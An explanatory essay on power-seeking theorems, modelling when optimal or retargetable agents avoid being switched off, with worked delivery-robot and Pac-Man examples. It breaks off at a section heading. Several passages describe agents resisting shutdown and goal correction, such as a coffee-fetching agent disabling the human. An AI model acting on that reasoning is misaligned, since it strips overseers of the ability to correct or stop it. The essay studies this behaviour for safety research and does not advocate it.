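# Shutdown as a loss of options: what power-seeking theorems imply for agents penalized for power

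## Modeling an agent that can be switched off

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent behaves when it pursues its goal as well as possible. An agent is anything that chooses actions to score well on a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a hypothetical machine far more capable than its makers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model shutdown as the loss of nearly all the agent's options and show that, in environments with enough symmetry, the best course of action for most goals avoids shutdown.

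Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". If most goals give a capable agent a reason to prevent that, designers need another safeguard. One candidate is to penalize the agent for power by lowering its score whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops both the theorems and a penalty of this sort, which he offers as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

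An agent with an off-switch and a penalty on its power might let someone switch it off, stop them, or switch itself off. Predicting which it will do requires a model of shutdown, and some seemingly minor choices in that model change the prediction.

### The informal argument

The argument that an agent has reason to avoid being switched off predates the theorems. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Once turned off, it plays no more chess, so by its own scoring any action that lets someone turn it off is very bad. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the argument more general and more careful. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers placed no value on survival. Bostrom limits this to "a fairly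 wide range of conditions" and notes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any one machine. The best-known version is Stuart Russell's, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy problem in which fetching coffee is the only source of reward, a human might switch the agent off, and a button disables the human. In the optimal solution the agent presses the button, even though it was given no survival instinct.

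In the same exchange, Yann LeCun, then one of the most prominent skeptics of such worries, replied that the machine no longer has a reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, and that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without "some safeguard terms in the objective". Neither reply refutes Russell's claim, which was about the toy problem as stated. But LeCun is right that a different objective can have a different solution. A penalty on power is one such safeguard term, and we can find out what it does by adding it to the objective and solving the problem again.

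### States, actions and rewards

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for an agent that acts step by step. Each has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. The rule depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before.

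Suppose a delivery robot is standing in a doorway beside a technician who has her hand on its switch. If the robot does nothing, she switches it off. If it drives into the workshop, she can never reach it again. From then on, it can stay where it is or move between the workshop and a storeroom, but it cannot return to the doorway. The four states are the doorway, off, the workshop and the storeroom, and the robot can stay on indefinitely in either of the last two.

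*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that doing nothing is one of every agent's actions, because its penalty compares each alternative with doing nothing. A robot that does nothing in the workshop stays on, but one that does nothing in the doorway is shut down. In the doorway, then, the robot accepts shutdown by doing nothing and resists it by driving off. If the technician had gone home for the evening, doing nothing would leave the robot running, and it would bring about shutdown if it pressed its own switch.

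The robot's behavior depends on its reward function, which gives a number to each state, and on the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

Suppose the reward is 0.6 in the workshop, 0.8 in the storeroom and 0.3 when off, with γ = 0.9. The doorway's reward is the same whatever the robot does next, so it can be left out of the comparison. The discount weights for the steps after the doorway sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Shutdown is worth 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and staying in the workshop is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Passing through the workshop and settling in the storeroom is worth the most, 0.9 × 0.6 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 7.02, so the optimal policy is to drive away from the technician.

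If the rewards for off and the storeroom are swapped, so that off carries 0.8 and the storeroom 0.3, shutdown is worth 7.2, the workshop still 5.4, and the storeroom route 2.97. The optimal policy is then to do nothing and let her press the switch. Only the assignment of rewards to states has changed. The theorems are based on counting how many such reassignments make shutdown optimal and how many do not.

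### Counting the robot's options

Turner and colleagues start their definition of "options" with states. A state is terminal if every action taken in it leads straight back to it. The off state is terminal, but the workshop isn't, because the robot can leave it even though it can also stay there forever.

An option is a distinct course of future states that the agent can bring about from its current state. Formally, it is a visit distribution, a discounted count of the agent's visits to each state under a given policy. Being in a state now adds 1 to that state's entry, being there one step later adds γ, two steps later adds γ², and so on. If transitions involve chance, the count uses expected visits. The entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

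From off, every policy gives the same tally: 10 on off and 0 everywhere else. The robot in the workshop has three:

- Stay put: 10 on the workshop.
- Drive to the storeroom and stay: 1 on the workshop, 9 on the storeroom.
- Shuttle back and forth: about 5.3 on the workshop and 4.7 on the storeroom.

A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. Visit distributions are useful because they separate what the environment allows from what the reward function favors. They also show which options are never strictly best. If the storeroom has a higher reward than the workshop, the robot should go there and stay; if it has a lower reward, the robot should never leave the workshop. No reward function makes shuttling between them strictly better than both. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated and leave it out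 of their counts where they can. The doorway has four visit distributions, one through shutdown and three through the workshop, and three of the four are non-dominated.

### POWER

A count of options does not show how much they are worth to an agent. The measure that Turner and colleagues use for this, written POWER in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is an average over goals. Draw a reward function at random, work out the best value attainable from a state, and average over many draws. With V*(s) for the best value attainable from state s and R(s) for the reward of s itself,

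POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control because it is already in that state. The factor in front cancels the growth of values as γ approaches 1, keeping the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. The usual choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at off can only stay there, so if off has reward r, its value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current reward leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER gives r. Since r averages 1/2, the POWER of off is 1/2.

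From the workshop, the robot can settle where it is or in the storeroom, so after the same normalization it gets the larger of the two rewards. Both rewards fall below a number x with probability x², so the larger one averages 2/3. The workshop and the storeroom therefore each have a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

With n places to settle, all n rewards fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the largest averages n/(n + 1). If some of those places take several steps to reach, the rewards collected on the way also count, and POWER equals n/(n + 1) only in the limit as γ approaches 1. For example, the doorway leads to three places (off, workshop, storeroom), but the robot must pass through the workshop to reach the storeroom. The doorway's POWER is (16 + γ + γ²)/24. This is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and the robot cares about little beyond the next step, 0.738 at γ = 0.9, and 3/4 in the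 limit as γ approaches 1.

Being able to visit a state is worth less than being able to stay in it. Suppose the robot could enter the storeroom but had to come straight out again. Turner and colleagues work out a case with this structure, and the POWER of the workshop would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 for a very patient agent. The gain from each extra place also shrinks quickly. Going from one place to two adds 1/6, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001. The off state differs from the rest of a large environment mostly because the rest offers some choice.

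These figures depend on the uniform draw, so they aren't properties of the building alone. Turner and colleagues point out that if the draw always puts the whole reward on the off state, that state has more POWER than any other. Their theorems therefore compare every draw with its reassignments and don't depend on the figure of 1/2.

### Permanent or reversible

A terminal off state means that nobody ever turns the robot back on. Real machines are often restarted, and it matters a good deal whether the model allows restarts.

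Suppose the technician restarts the robot in the workshop after k steps and leaves it alone from then on. The POWER of the off state becomes 2/3 − (1 − γᵏ)/6. With γ = 0.99 and a restart after one step, that is 0.665, against 0.667 in the workshop, so a patient robot loses almost nothing. If the shutdown lasts 100 steps, the figure is 0.561, and the robot loses nearly two thirds as much POWER as it would in a permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the width of the reward range. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.01.

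This calculation assumes that the robot restarts with the same goal and the same freedom to act on it. But operators often switch a system off because they intend to change it. If the robot restarts with a new reward function, it no longer pursues the old one, so the shutdown is effectively permanent when measured by the old reward function. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it will do less for those goals if it no longer has them. Shutdown followed by correction, the case most people have in mind, is therefore usually better modeled as a terminal state.

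### One off state or many

The robot has a single off state, but we could split it into two, one with the lights on and one with the lights out. These are different conditions of the world, and a reward function could in principle assign them different rewards.

Splitting the off state into several, one for each condition in which the robot could leave the world, makes shutdown more attractive if the robot can choose among them. With a single off state and γ near 1, the off state has the highest of three independent rewards one time in three. With ten off states to choose from, one of them would have the highest of twelve rewards ten times in twelve, so most reward functions would favor shutdown. Each off state still has a POWER of 1/2 by itself. The gain is in the POWER of the state from which the robot chooses among them.

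Adding off states makes shutdown the better choice more often only if the agent controls which one it gets. If the technician or chance picks among the ten, accepting shutdown earns the average of ten rewards, which is usually close to 1/2. That average beats the better of workshop and storeroom only about 26% of the time, down from 33% with one off state.

Critics have used this freedom to call the theorems subjective, because drawing the diagram differently can reverse the conclusion. Turner once agreed, but he rejects the objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. The agent's design includes an encoding of states, such as the set of possible camera images or Pac-Man screens, and that encoding and the task's dynamics together determine the diagram. It is false to claim that the encoding represents death by the red ghost in Pac-Man as an astronomical number of different states. Turner concedes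 that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to head for the ghost.

This seems right for an agent that exists, but it settles less for one that nobody has built, because the encoding is a guess. Counting terminal states can also mislead. In Turner's Pac-Man example, the game-over screen displays the final configuration, so different deaths count as different terminal states, and some of the options the player keeps by avoiding the ghost are other ways of losing. Concluding that an agent will avoid this shutdown now is therefore weaker than concluding that it will avoid shutdown altogether.

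The split also determines whether LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee can be true in the model. With a single off state, no reward function can distinguish a robot that is off after delivering the coffee from one that is off before. Suppose instead that these conditions have separate states, and that the reward is 1 in every state where the coffee has been delivered, whether the robot is on or off. The robot then has a reason to avoid being switched off before delivery, but is indifferent afterwards because it receives 1 per step either way. A goal about the world outside the robot generally needs several off states to be stated properly.

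### What the off state pays

In the theorems, the reward for being off can vary as freely as any other. Some reward functions rate being off highest, and an optimal agent accepts shutdown only under those. Work on attainable utility (the most of a given goal that an agent could achieve from its present position) instead gives being off a value of zero. In one example, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli use a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on and 0 once it is off. An agent that permanently disables its off switch can attain 1/(1 − γ) of that goal, which is 250 at the discount rate of γ = 0.996 in their experiments, while an agent that is off can attain none. Their randomly drawn goals, with rewards between 0 and 1, also have an attainable utility of zero after an episode ends.

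With the robot's rewards drawn as before, and γ close to 1, fixing off at zero changes its POWER as follows.

| State | Off reward free | Off reward fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0 |
| Workshop or storeroom | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Doorway | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The drop from workshop to off is four times as large in the right-hand column, 2/3 instead of 1/6. The doorway's value is also lower in that column, because no goal could favor shutdown any longer.

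Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. They assign shutdown a value of zero, which loses no generality because the value of acting may be positive or negative. If the human decides at random, regardless of whether the action is good, the robot acts when that value is positive and switches itself off when it is negative, because waiting is never strictly better.

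*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that when death is worth zero and all other rewards are non-negative, an idealized agent that knows its environment avoids certain death as long as some alternative has positive value, but if all other rewards are negative, it seeks death at the first opportunity. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 for staying on and zero for being off, the robot in the doorway goes into the workshop. Subtracting 1 from the two rewards for staying on makes them −0.4 and −0.2, and the robot then lets the technician press the switch. Subtracting 1 from the off reward as well would leave the robot's original choice unchanged, because adding the same constant to every state's reward never alters which policy is best.

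Death can also end up with a reward of zero without anyone choosing that value. Martin and colleagues show that if an agent's predictions stop at death and the remaining probability isn't assigned to any outcome, the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with reward zero.

A theorem about most reward functions therefore does not carry over unchanged to an agent whose off state always has zero reward. The theorems rely on reassigning rewards among the states, which requires that the off state be able to receive any of those rewards. If the off state's reward is fixed at zero and every other state's reward is positive, every such reward function favors avoiding shutdown, and showing this requires no symmetry or counting argument.

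## Counting options: when optimal agents avoid shutdown

The robot in the doorway drives away when off has a reward of 0.3 and lets the technician press the switch when off has 0.8. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 to off, the workshop and the storeroom. With γ = 0.9, they give these results:

| Off | Workshop | Storeroom | Value of shutdown | Best value of driving away | Optimal plan |
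|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 7.02 | Settle in the storeroom |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | Settle in the workshop |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.75 | Settle in the storeroom |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 | Settle in the workshop |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.13 | Shut down |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | Shut down |

Four of the six assignments favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that such majorities hold for any set of rewards, provided the options on the two sides of the choice match up in a certain way. Checking for that match doesn't require calculating any values.

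### Orbits and "most"

A permutation φ is a rule for rearranging the states, and φ·R is the reward function produced by moving R's rewards along with the states. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. The robot has four states, counting the doorway, so a reward function with four different rewards has an orbit of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 members. The table lists the six in which the doorway keeps its reward. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has only four members, one for each state that can have the reward of 1.

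Now let f(R) be 1 if driving away is optimal under R and 0 if it isn't, and let g(R) do the same for shutdown. Turner and colleagues write f ≥most g when, for every reward function R,

(number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) > g(R′)) ≥ (number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) < g(R′)).

In the orbit with a single 1, the robot drives away if the 1 is on the workshop or the storeroom and shuts down if it is on the off state. If the 1 is on the doorway, nothing the robot does next earns any reward, so both actions are optimal. Ties count for neither side, so the count is two to one in favor of driving away.

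This relation is weaker than the word "most" suggests, since an even split satisfies it, but it is also demanding in that it must hold in every orbit. Where they can, Turner and colleagues also show that the reverse relation fails, which rules out the possibility that every orbit is evenly split.

The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function. A permutation can rearrange a probability distribution over reward functions, so a distribution has an orbit too. If the distribution is symmetric across states, as the uniform distribution behind the POWER figures is, every permutation leaves it unchanged. Its orbit then has one member, so an inequality that holds for "most" of the orbit simply holds for that distribution.

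### The swapping argument

The proofs work by pairing reward functions. Let φ swap off and the workshop, and let R be any reward function under which shutdown is strictly best.

1. Under R, being off forever beats staying in the workshop forever, so off has the higher reward.
2. Under φ·R, the workshop has the reward that off had before. Staying there is now worth what shutdown was worth, and shutdown is worth only what staying in the workshop was worth. Driving away is therefore strictly better.
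3. Applying φ again restores R, so two different reward functions that favor shutdown can never have the same partner.
4. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many members that favor driving away as members that favor shutdown.

In the table, this swap pairs the fifth row with the second and the sixth with the fourth. But not every row where the robot avoids shutdown pairs with one where it shuts down. Swapping off and the workshop in the first row gives the third, and the robot drives to the storeroom in both. Because the storeroom is an extra option with no counterpart on the shutdown side, the robot avoids shutdown in more rows than it chooses it.

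Swapping off with the storeroom instead pairs the fifth row with the third and the sixth with the first. Each assignment that favors shutdown then has two partners that favor driving away, and all four partners are different. Turner and colleagues left open whether having several such permutations guarantees a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that it does. If n permutations each turn any reward function that favors the smaller set of outcomes into one that favors the larger set, and all the results are distinct, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The theorem also covers agents that do not optimize.

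### A result for every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues compares two actions, a and b, in a state s. Let F(a) be the set of options that begin with a, each written as a visit distribution, and define F(b) likewise. F(a) contains a copy of F(b) if some permutation φ, made up only of two-way swaps, turns every option in F(b) into an option in F(a). The visits must match at every discount rate, so their timing must match too.

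Given such a copy, the proposition has two parts, both valid for every γ from 0 to 1:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking b, then expected POWER after a ≥most expected POWER after b.
- If a and b (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways from s to the states that lie beyond them, then P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(b is optimal at s).

For a single known reward function, the probability P is either 1 or 0. If F(a) also contains an option outside the copy that is strictly best for some goal, the reverse relations fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

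The robot meets all these conditions. Let a be driving away and b be doing nothing. F(b) has one member, which visits the doorway once and then off at every later step. Swapping off with the workshop gives a member of F(a), which visits the doorway once and then the workshop at every later step. The robot can't return to the doorway, and each side of the choice has only one way in. Settling in the storeroom is the option left over. So however patient the robot is, no orbit has a majority in favor of shutdown.

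The proposition also applies beyond off-switches. Turner and colleagues suggest that it gives a robot crossing a room a reason not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options.

### Where a patient agent ends up

Exact copies are rare in large environments because the timing must also match. But timing doesn't matter if the agent is patient enough. Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Even a million steps spent reaching a state don't affect that average.

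The share of time the agent eventually spends in each state does matter. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution and define it as the limit of (1 − γ) times the visit distribution as γ approaches 1. From the doorway, the robot can spend all its time switched off, all in the workshop, or all in the storeroom. It can also alternate between the two rooms, spending half its time in each, but that is never strictly best.

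Let A and B be two sets of these long-run behaviors. Suppose that a permutation of two-way exchanges turns every member of A into a member of B. Suppose also that the behaviors outside both sets, leaving aside those that are never strictly best, visit none of the states that A and B visit. Then

P(some behavior in B maximizes average reward) ≥most P(some behavior in A maximizes average reward).

The swap requires that the other behaviors share no states with A or B. If one did, moving rewards could make it the best choice, and the pairing would fail. As in Proposition 6.9, the reverse relation fails if B has an extra behavior that is strictly best for some goal.

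Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. Let x be any state that the agent can be sure of reaching and then stay in forever, and suppose there is at least one other such state, y. Then

P(some behavior other than staying in x is best) ≥most P(staying in x is best),

and if there is a third such state, the reverse relation fails. To derive this from the theorem, put staying in x into A and every other behavior into B, then exchange x and y. Staying in x becomes staying in y, which is in B. No behavior is left outside the two sets, so the requirement about shared states holds automatically. This makes the corollary much easier to apply than the theorem, since the analyst only has to find other states where the agent can stay.

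The corollary is about where the agent ends up, not which states it enters on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. Most reward functions don't make it optimal to idle there forever, but the robot may still cross that spot many times. The agent can't leave a terminal off state, however, so a policy that ends up anywhere else must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

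### Applying the results to a model

To find out what the results imply for a given agent, work through the following steps:

1. Choose a state in which the agent still has a choice, and identify the actions that lead to shutdown and those that avoid it. If every action leads to shutdown, there is nothing to compare. Turner and colleagues expect agents of this kind to stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", and the model has to settle whether it is.
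2. List the long-run behaviors that remain available on each side, and drop those that are never strictly best.
3. Look for exchanges of states that turn every behavior ending in off into one that keeps the agent running.
4. See what is left over on the running side, and count how many different exchanges work. Leftover behaviors can make the majority strict, and additional exchanges can make it larger.
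5. Check the timing. If the exchange also matches the visits step by step, the conclusion can hold at every discount rate. If it matches only the end points, the conclusion is about average reward.

The third step is easier in regular environments. For example, if an agent can move with certainty among three similar rooms, every behavior in one room has counterparts in the other two, and the exchange only has to change the room number.

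Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a position in Pac-Man. They drop the usual score and allow any reward function over game states. A ghost is immediately to the player's left, so moving left ends the game in a terminal state. Moving in another direction keeps thousands of other long-run behaviors available, none of which the player can reach by moving left. The corollary applies because many of those behaviors consist of staying in one state. Moving left is therefore not optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the real score.

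Turner and Tadepalli reduce this position to three outcomes: death by the ghost, a cherry and an apple. They assign these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible orders. Death has the highest utility in two of the orders, and the player survives in the other four, which is the same two-to-one majority as in the robot example. Death by the ghost corresponds to the robot being off, and the fruits to the two rooms.

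### How large the majority is

We can calculate the exact majority when every reward is different and the agent maximizes average reward. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching any of m off states and any of n other states in which it can stay, and that it can't keep circling through any states besides these. Its long-run average reward is then a weighted average of the rewards in these m + n end states, so it does best by settling in the one with the highest reward.

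Fix the rewards of all the states that the agent only passes through. The other m + n rewards can go to the end states in (m + n)! orders. Each end state has the highest reward in (m + n − 1)! of those orders, so the highest reward falls on an off state in m × (m + n − 1)! of them. The share of the orbit that favors shutdown is therefore

m × (m + n − 1)! / (m + n)! = m/(m + n).

| Off states (m) | Other end states (n) | Share of each orbit that favors shutdown |
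|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 9 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/5 |

The doorway robot is in the top row, and 8 of the 24 members of its orbit favor shutdown. In a building with nine rooms to settle in, the share falls to a tenth. Off can swap places with each of the nine rooms, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees a majority of at least nine to one against shutdown. The actual ratio in this case is exactly nine to one.

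In the bottom row, the robot can choose which of three parking bays it is in when the technician switches it off, and the model treats these as three off states. Theorem 6.13 still holds, but it now implies that most reward functions favor shutdown. Exchanging the workshop with one bay and the storeroom with another turns every way of staying on into a way of being off, with the third bay left over. The theorem favors the larger set of end states, whether or not the agent is running in them. The result therefore depends on m and n, which the agent's encoding of states determines, as *MDPs are not subjective* argues.

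Corollary 6.14 also holds with three bays, but it is easy to misuse here. Each bay is the best place to end up for only one fifth of the orbit, so the robot tends not to end up in any given bay. This doesn't mean that the robot tends to avoid the bays altogether, because each bay is best for a different fifth of the orbit, and together these make up three fifths. Turner and colleagues give a similar warning about POWER. If a first state has less POWER than a second under most distributions, and the second has less than a third under most distributions, there may still be no majority under which all three are in that order, because different members of the orbit can make up each majority.

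### Staying in a state and passing through it

The corollary applies to the workshop as much as to off. Settling in the workshop is optimal under only two of the six assignments at the start of this section, but the robot enters it under four, because it has to go through the workshop to reach the storeroom. So optimal robots tend not to end up in the workshop, but they don't tend to avoid it.

The same mistake is possible when shutdown is temporary. If the technician always restarts the robot in the workshop, off is not a terminal state. Whether the robot drives away or does nothing, it can still settle in either room, and the delay doesn't affect its average reward over an unlimited future. Both actions are therefore optimal under every reward function. An analyst who counted off as a terminal state would predict that the robot resists shutdown, although it has no reason to.

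### When there is no symmetry

Suppose the robot now leaves the doorway through a corridor where it can't stop, with two rooms at the far end where it can. The robot reaches its end state in one step if it shuts down and in two if it drives away. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because no exchange of states can turn "off at every later step" into "one step in the corridor, then a room". Corollary 6.14 still applies, and for a robot that maximizes average reward, a third of the reward functions in each orbit with distinct rewards favor shutdown.

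If the robot is impatient, most reward assignments can favor shutdown instead. With γ = 0.5, the corridor counts as much as everything after it. After rescaling, shutdown is worth the reward for off, and driving away is worth half the corridor's reward plus half the better room's. Of the 120 ways to assign rewards of 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 to the five states, 70 favor shutdown.

To check this, fix the doorway's reward and rank the other four. They can go to off, the corridor and the two rooms in 24 ways:

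- If off has the highest of the four, shutdown is best in all 6 cases.
- If off has the second highest, shutdown is again best in all 6. For example, if the doorway has 0 and off has 14, then driving away is worth at most (15 + 12)/2 = 13.5.
- If off has the third highest, shutdown is best in the 2 cases where the corridor has the lowest.
- If off has the lowest, shutdown is never best.

That makes 14 of 24, and the count is the same whichever reward the doorway has. Shutdown does well here because these rewards are bunched near the top with a long tail below. Driving away mixes two rewards, so one low reward lowers the mixture's value, whereas shutdown gives a single reward throughout.

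Randomness can break the symmetry even for a perfectly patient robot. Suppose that driving away fails half the time and leaves the robot stuck in the corridor forever. Its average reward from driving away is then half the corridor's reward plus half the better room's, as before, and again 70 of the 120 assignments favor shutdown. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because off is now the only state the robot can be sure of ending up in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of behaviors that are only "almost similar" to future work.

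In both examples, the theorems' conditions fail and the majority reverses. That won't happen in every model without symmetry. When the conditions fail, the theorems don't determine the answer, and the analyst has to solve the model for the reward functions of interest.

### From average reward to discounting

Most agents in reinforcement learning discount later rewards, so the counts for average reward apply to them only if γ is close enough to 1. In the original layout, with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the best choice depends on γ only in the third row of the table. Shutdown is worth 0.6 per step there, and going to the storeroom is worth (1 − γ) × 0.3 + γ × 0.8, because the robot must first pass through the workshop, where the reward is 0.3. If γ is below 0.6, shutdown is worth more, and three of the six assignments favor it instead of two.

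Raising the middle reward from 0.6 to 0.79 moves the threshold to γ = 0.98. A robot with γ = 0.9, which counted as patient in the first example, then favors shutdown in half of the six assignments. The threshold approaches 1 as the two highest rewards get closer together, so no discount rate below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1, so each orbit with distinct rewards has a threshold for γ above which the counts for average reward are correct. They also show that POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave the corresponding link for optimal actions to future work. Turner summarizes the theory in his thesis by writing that most reward functions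 have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. This is correct for average reward with a single terminal off state and other end states that the agent can be sure of reaching. For a discounting agent, the claim requires either the stricter symmetry of Proposition 6.9 or a check that γ is above the threshold.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

For most goals, the optimal action can be the one that leads to less POWER, as Turner and colleagues show with a small example. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach any of three end states. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

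The extra end state is best for one goal in three, and for those goals it is optimal to move to the more powerful position. For the other goals, the best end state is available either way, but going through the more powerful position takes longer. POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a minority of them can raise it. The probability that an action is optimal depends instead on how many goals it is optimal for.

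The conflict can't arise at a fork where the two actions lead to separate sets of end states and one set contains a copy of the other. For an agent that maximizes average reward, the action leading to the larger set tends to bring more POWER and to be optimal. A choice between permanent shutdown and staying on is usually a fork of this kind, because nothing the agent could do while running is available once it is off. A choice between two ways of staying on often lacks this structure. If the robot could drive straight into the workshop or first collect a master key that opens a third room, the key would give it more POWER. But a robot whose goal ranks the workshop or the storeroom highest has no use for the key, so it does better to go straight in unless collecting the key itself brings a high reward.

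## Checking agents that are not optimal

The counts so far assume that the robot always finds the best plan. Real agents make mistakes, settle for plans that are good enough, or learn from limited practice, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover them. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its goal moves its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The swapping argument used optimality only to show that exchanging two rewards would change the robot's choice, so it also works for any other procedure whose choice changes in the same way.

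### Simple retargetability

Let A be the outcomes in which the agent is off and B the outcomes in which it keeps running. The agent's goal depends on a parameter θ, which is usually a reward or utility function but can be anything whose parts can be rearranged. Θ is the set of parameters under consideration, and p(A | θ) is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ.

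The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The same φ has to work for every parameter that favors A, and Θ has to contain all permutations of its members. Proposition 3.4 states that when the conditions hold, at least as many parameters in every orbit favor B as favor A. The proof is the pairing from the previous section.

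The definition is one-directional because it places no condition on parameters that already favor B. A procedure that always keeps the agent running therefore counts as retargetable from A to B, even though changing the goal does not affect it. "Retargetable" here does not mean that an operator can steer the agent wherever she likes.

### The ghost, the cherry and the apple

In the Pac-Man position with three outcomes, A contains death by the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. For six decision procedures, the table gives the probability that the player survives under each of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The noisy chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational, picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. The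 satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3. The random chooser gives each outcome the same chance, and the stubborn chooser always picks death by the ghost.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Noisy | Satisficer | Random | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
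| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | >0.999 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | >0.999 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The maximizer shows the same two-to-one majority as the delivery robot. It dies in the top two rows, and swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's makes it survive, so it is retargetable. The minimizer also dies in two rows and survives in four, but it dies when the ghost has the lowest utility. The minimizer therefore avoids the ghost as often as the maximizer does, even though it pursues the exact opposite of its goal.

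The random chooser is trivially retargetable. It survives two times in three whatever the utilities are, so death is not the likelier outcome in any row and no swap is needed.

The satisficer never favors death either, but it strictly favors survival in only two rows and is evenly split in the other four. The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's version of this table gives a strict majority of two thirds for all the procedures it covers, which is wrong for this satisficer. Their theorem still holds, because it compares the rows that favor survival with those that favor death and ignores ties.

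The stubborn chooser is the only one of the six that fails the condition, because it favors death in every row, however the utilities are permuted. A robot wired to stand still whenever a technician has her hand on its switch would fail in the same way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to drive off.

Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples shows that the number of outcomes can differ from the number of parameter settings that lead to them. Suppose the player's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the player goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and to a fruit otherwise. Five settings favor survival and one favors death, although there are only two fruits. If the rule is reversed, so that the player eats a fruit only if the number is 1, five settings favor death. No permutation can turn five different numbers into 1, so the procedure is no longer retargetable toward survival,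 even though there are still more ways to survive than to die. Whether most settings favor the larger set of outcomes therefore depends on how the procedure responds to its parameter.

### Counting with several swaps

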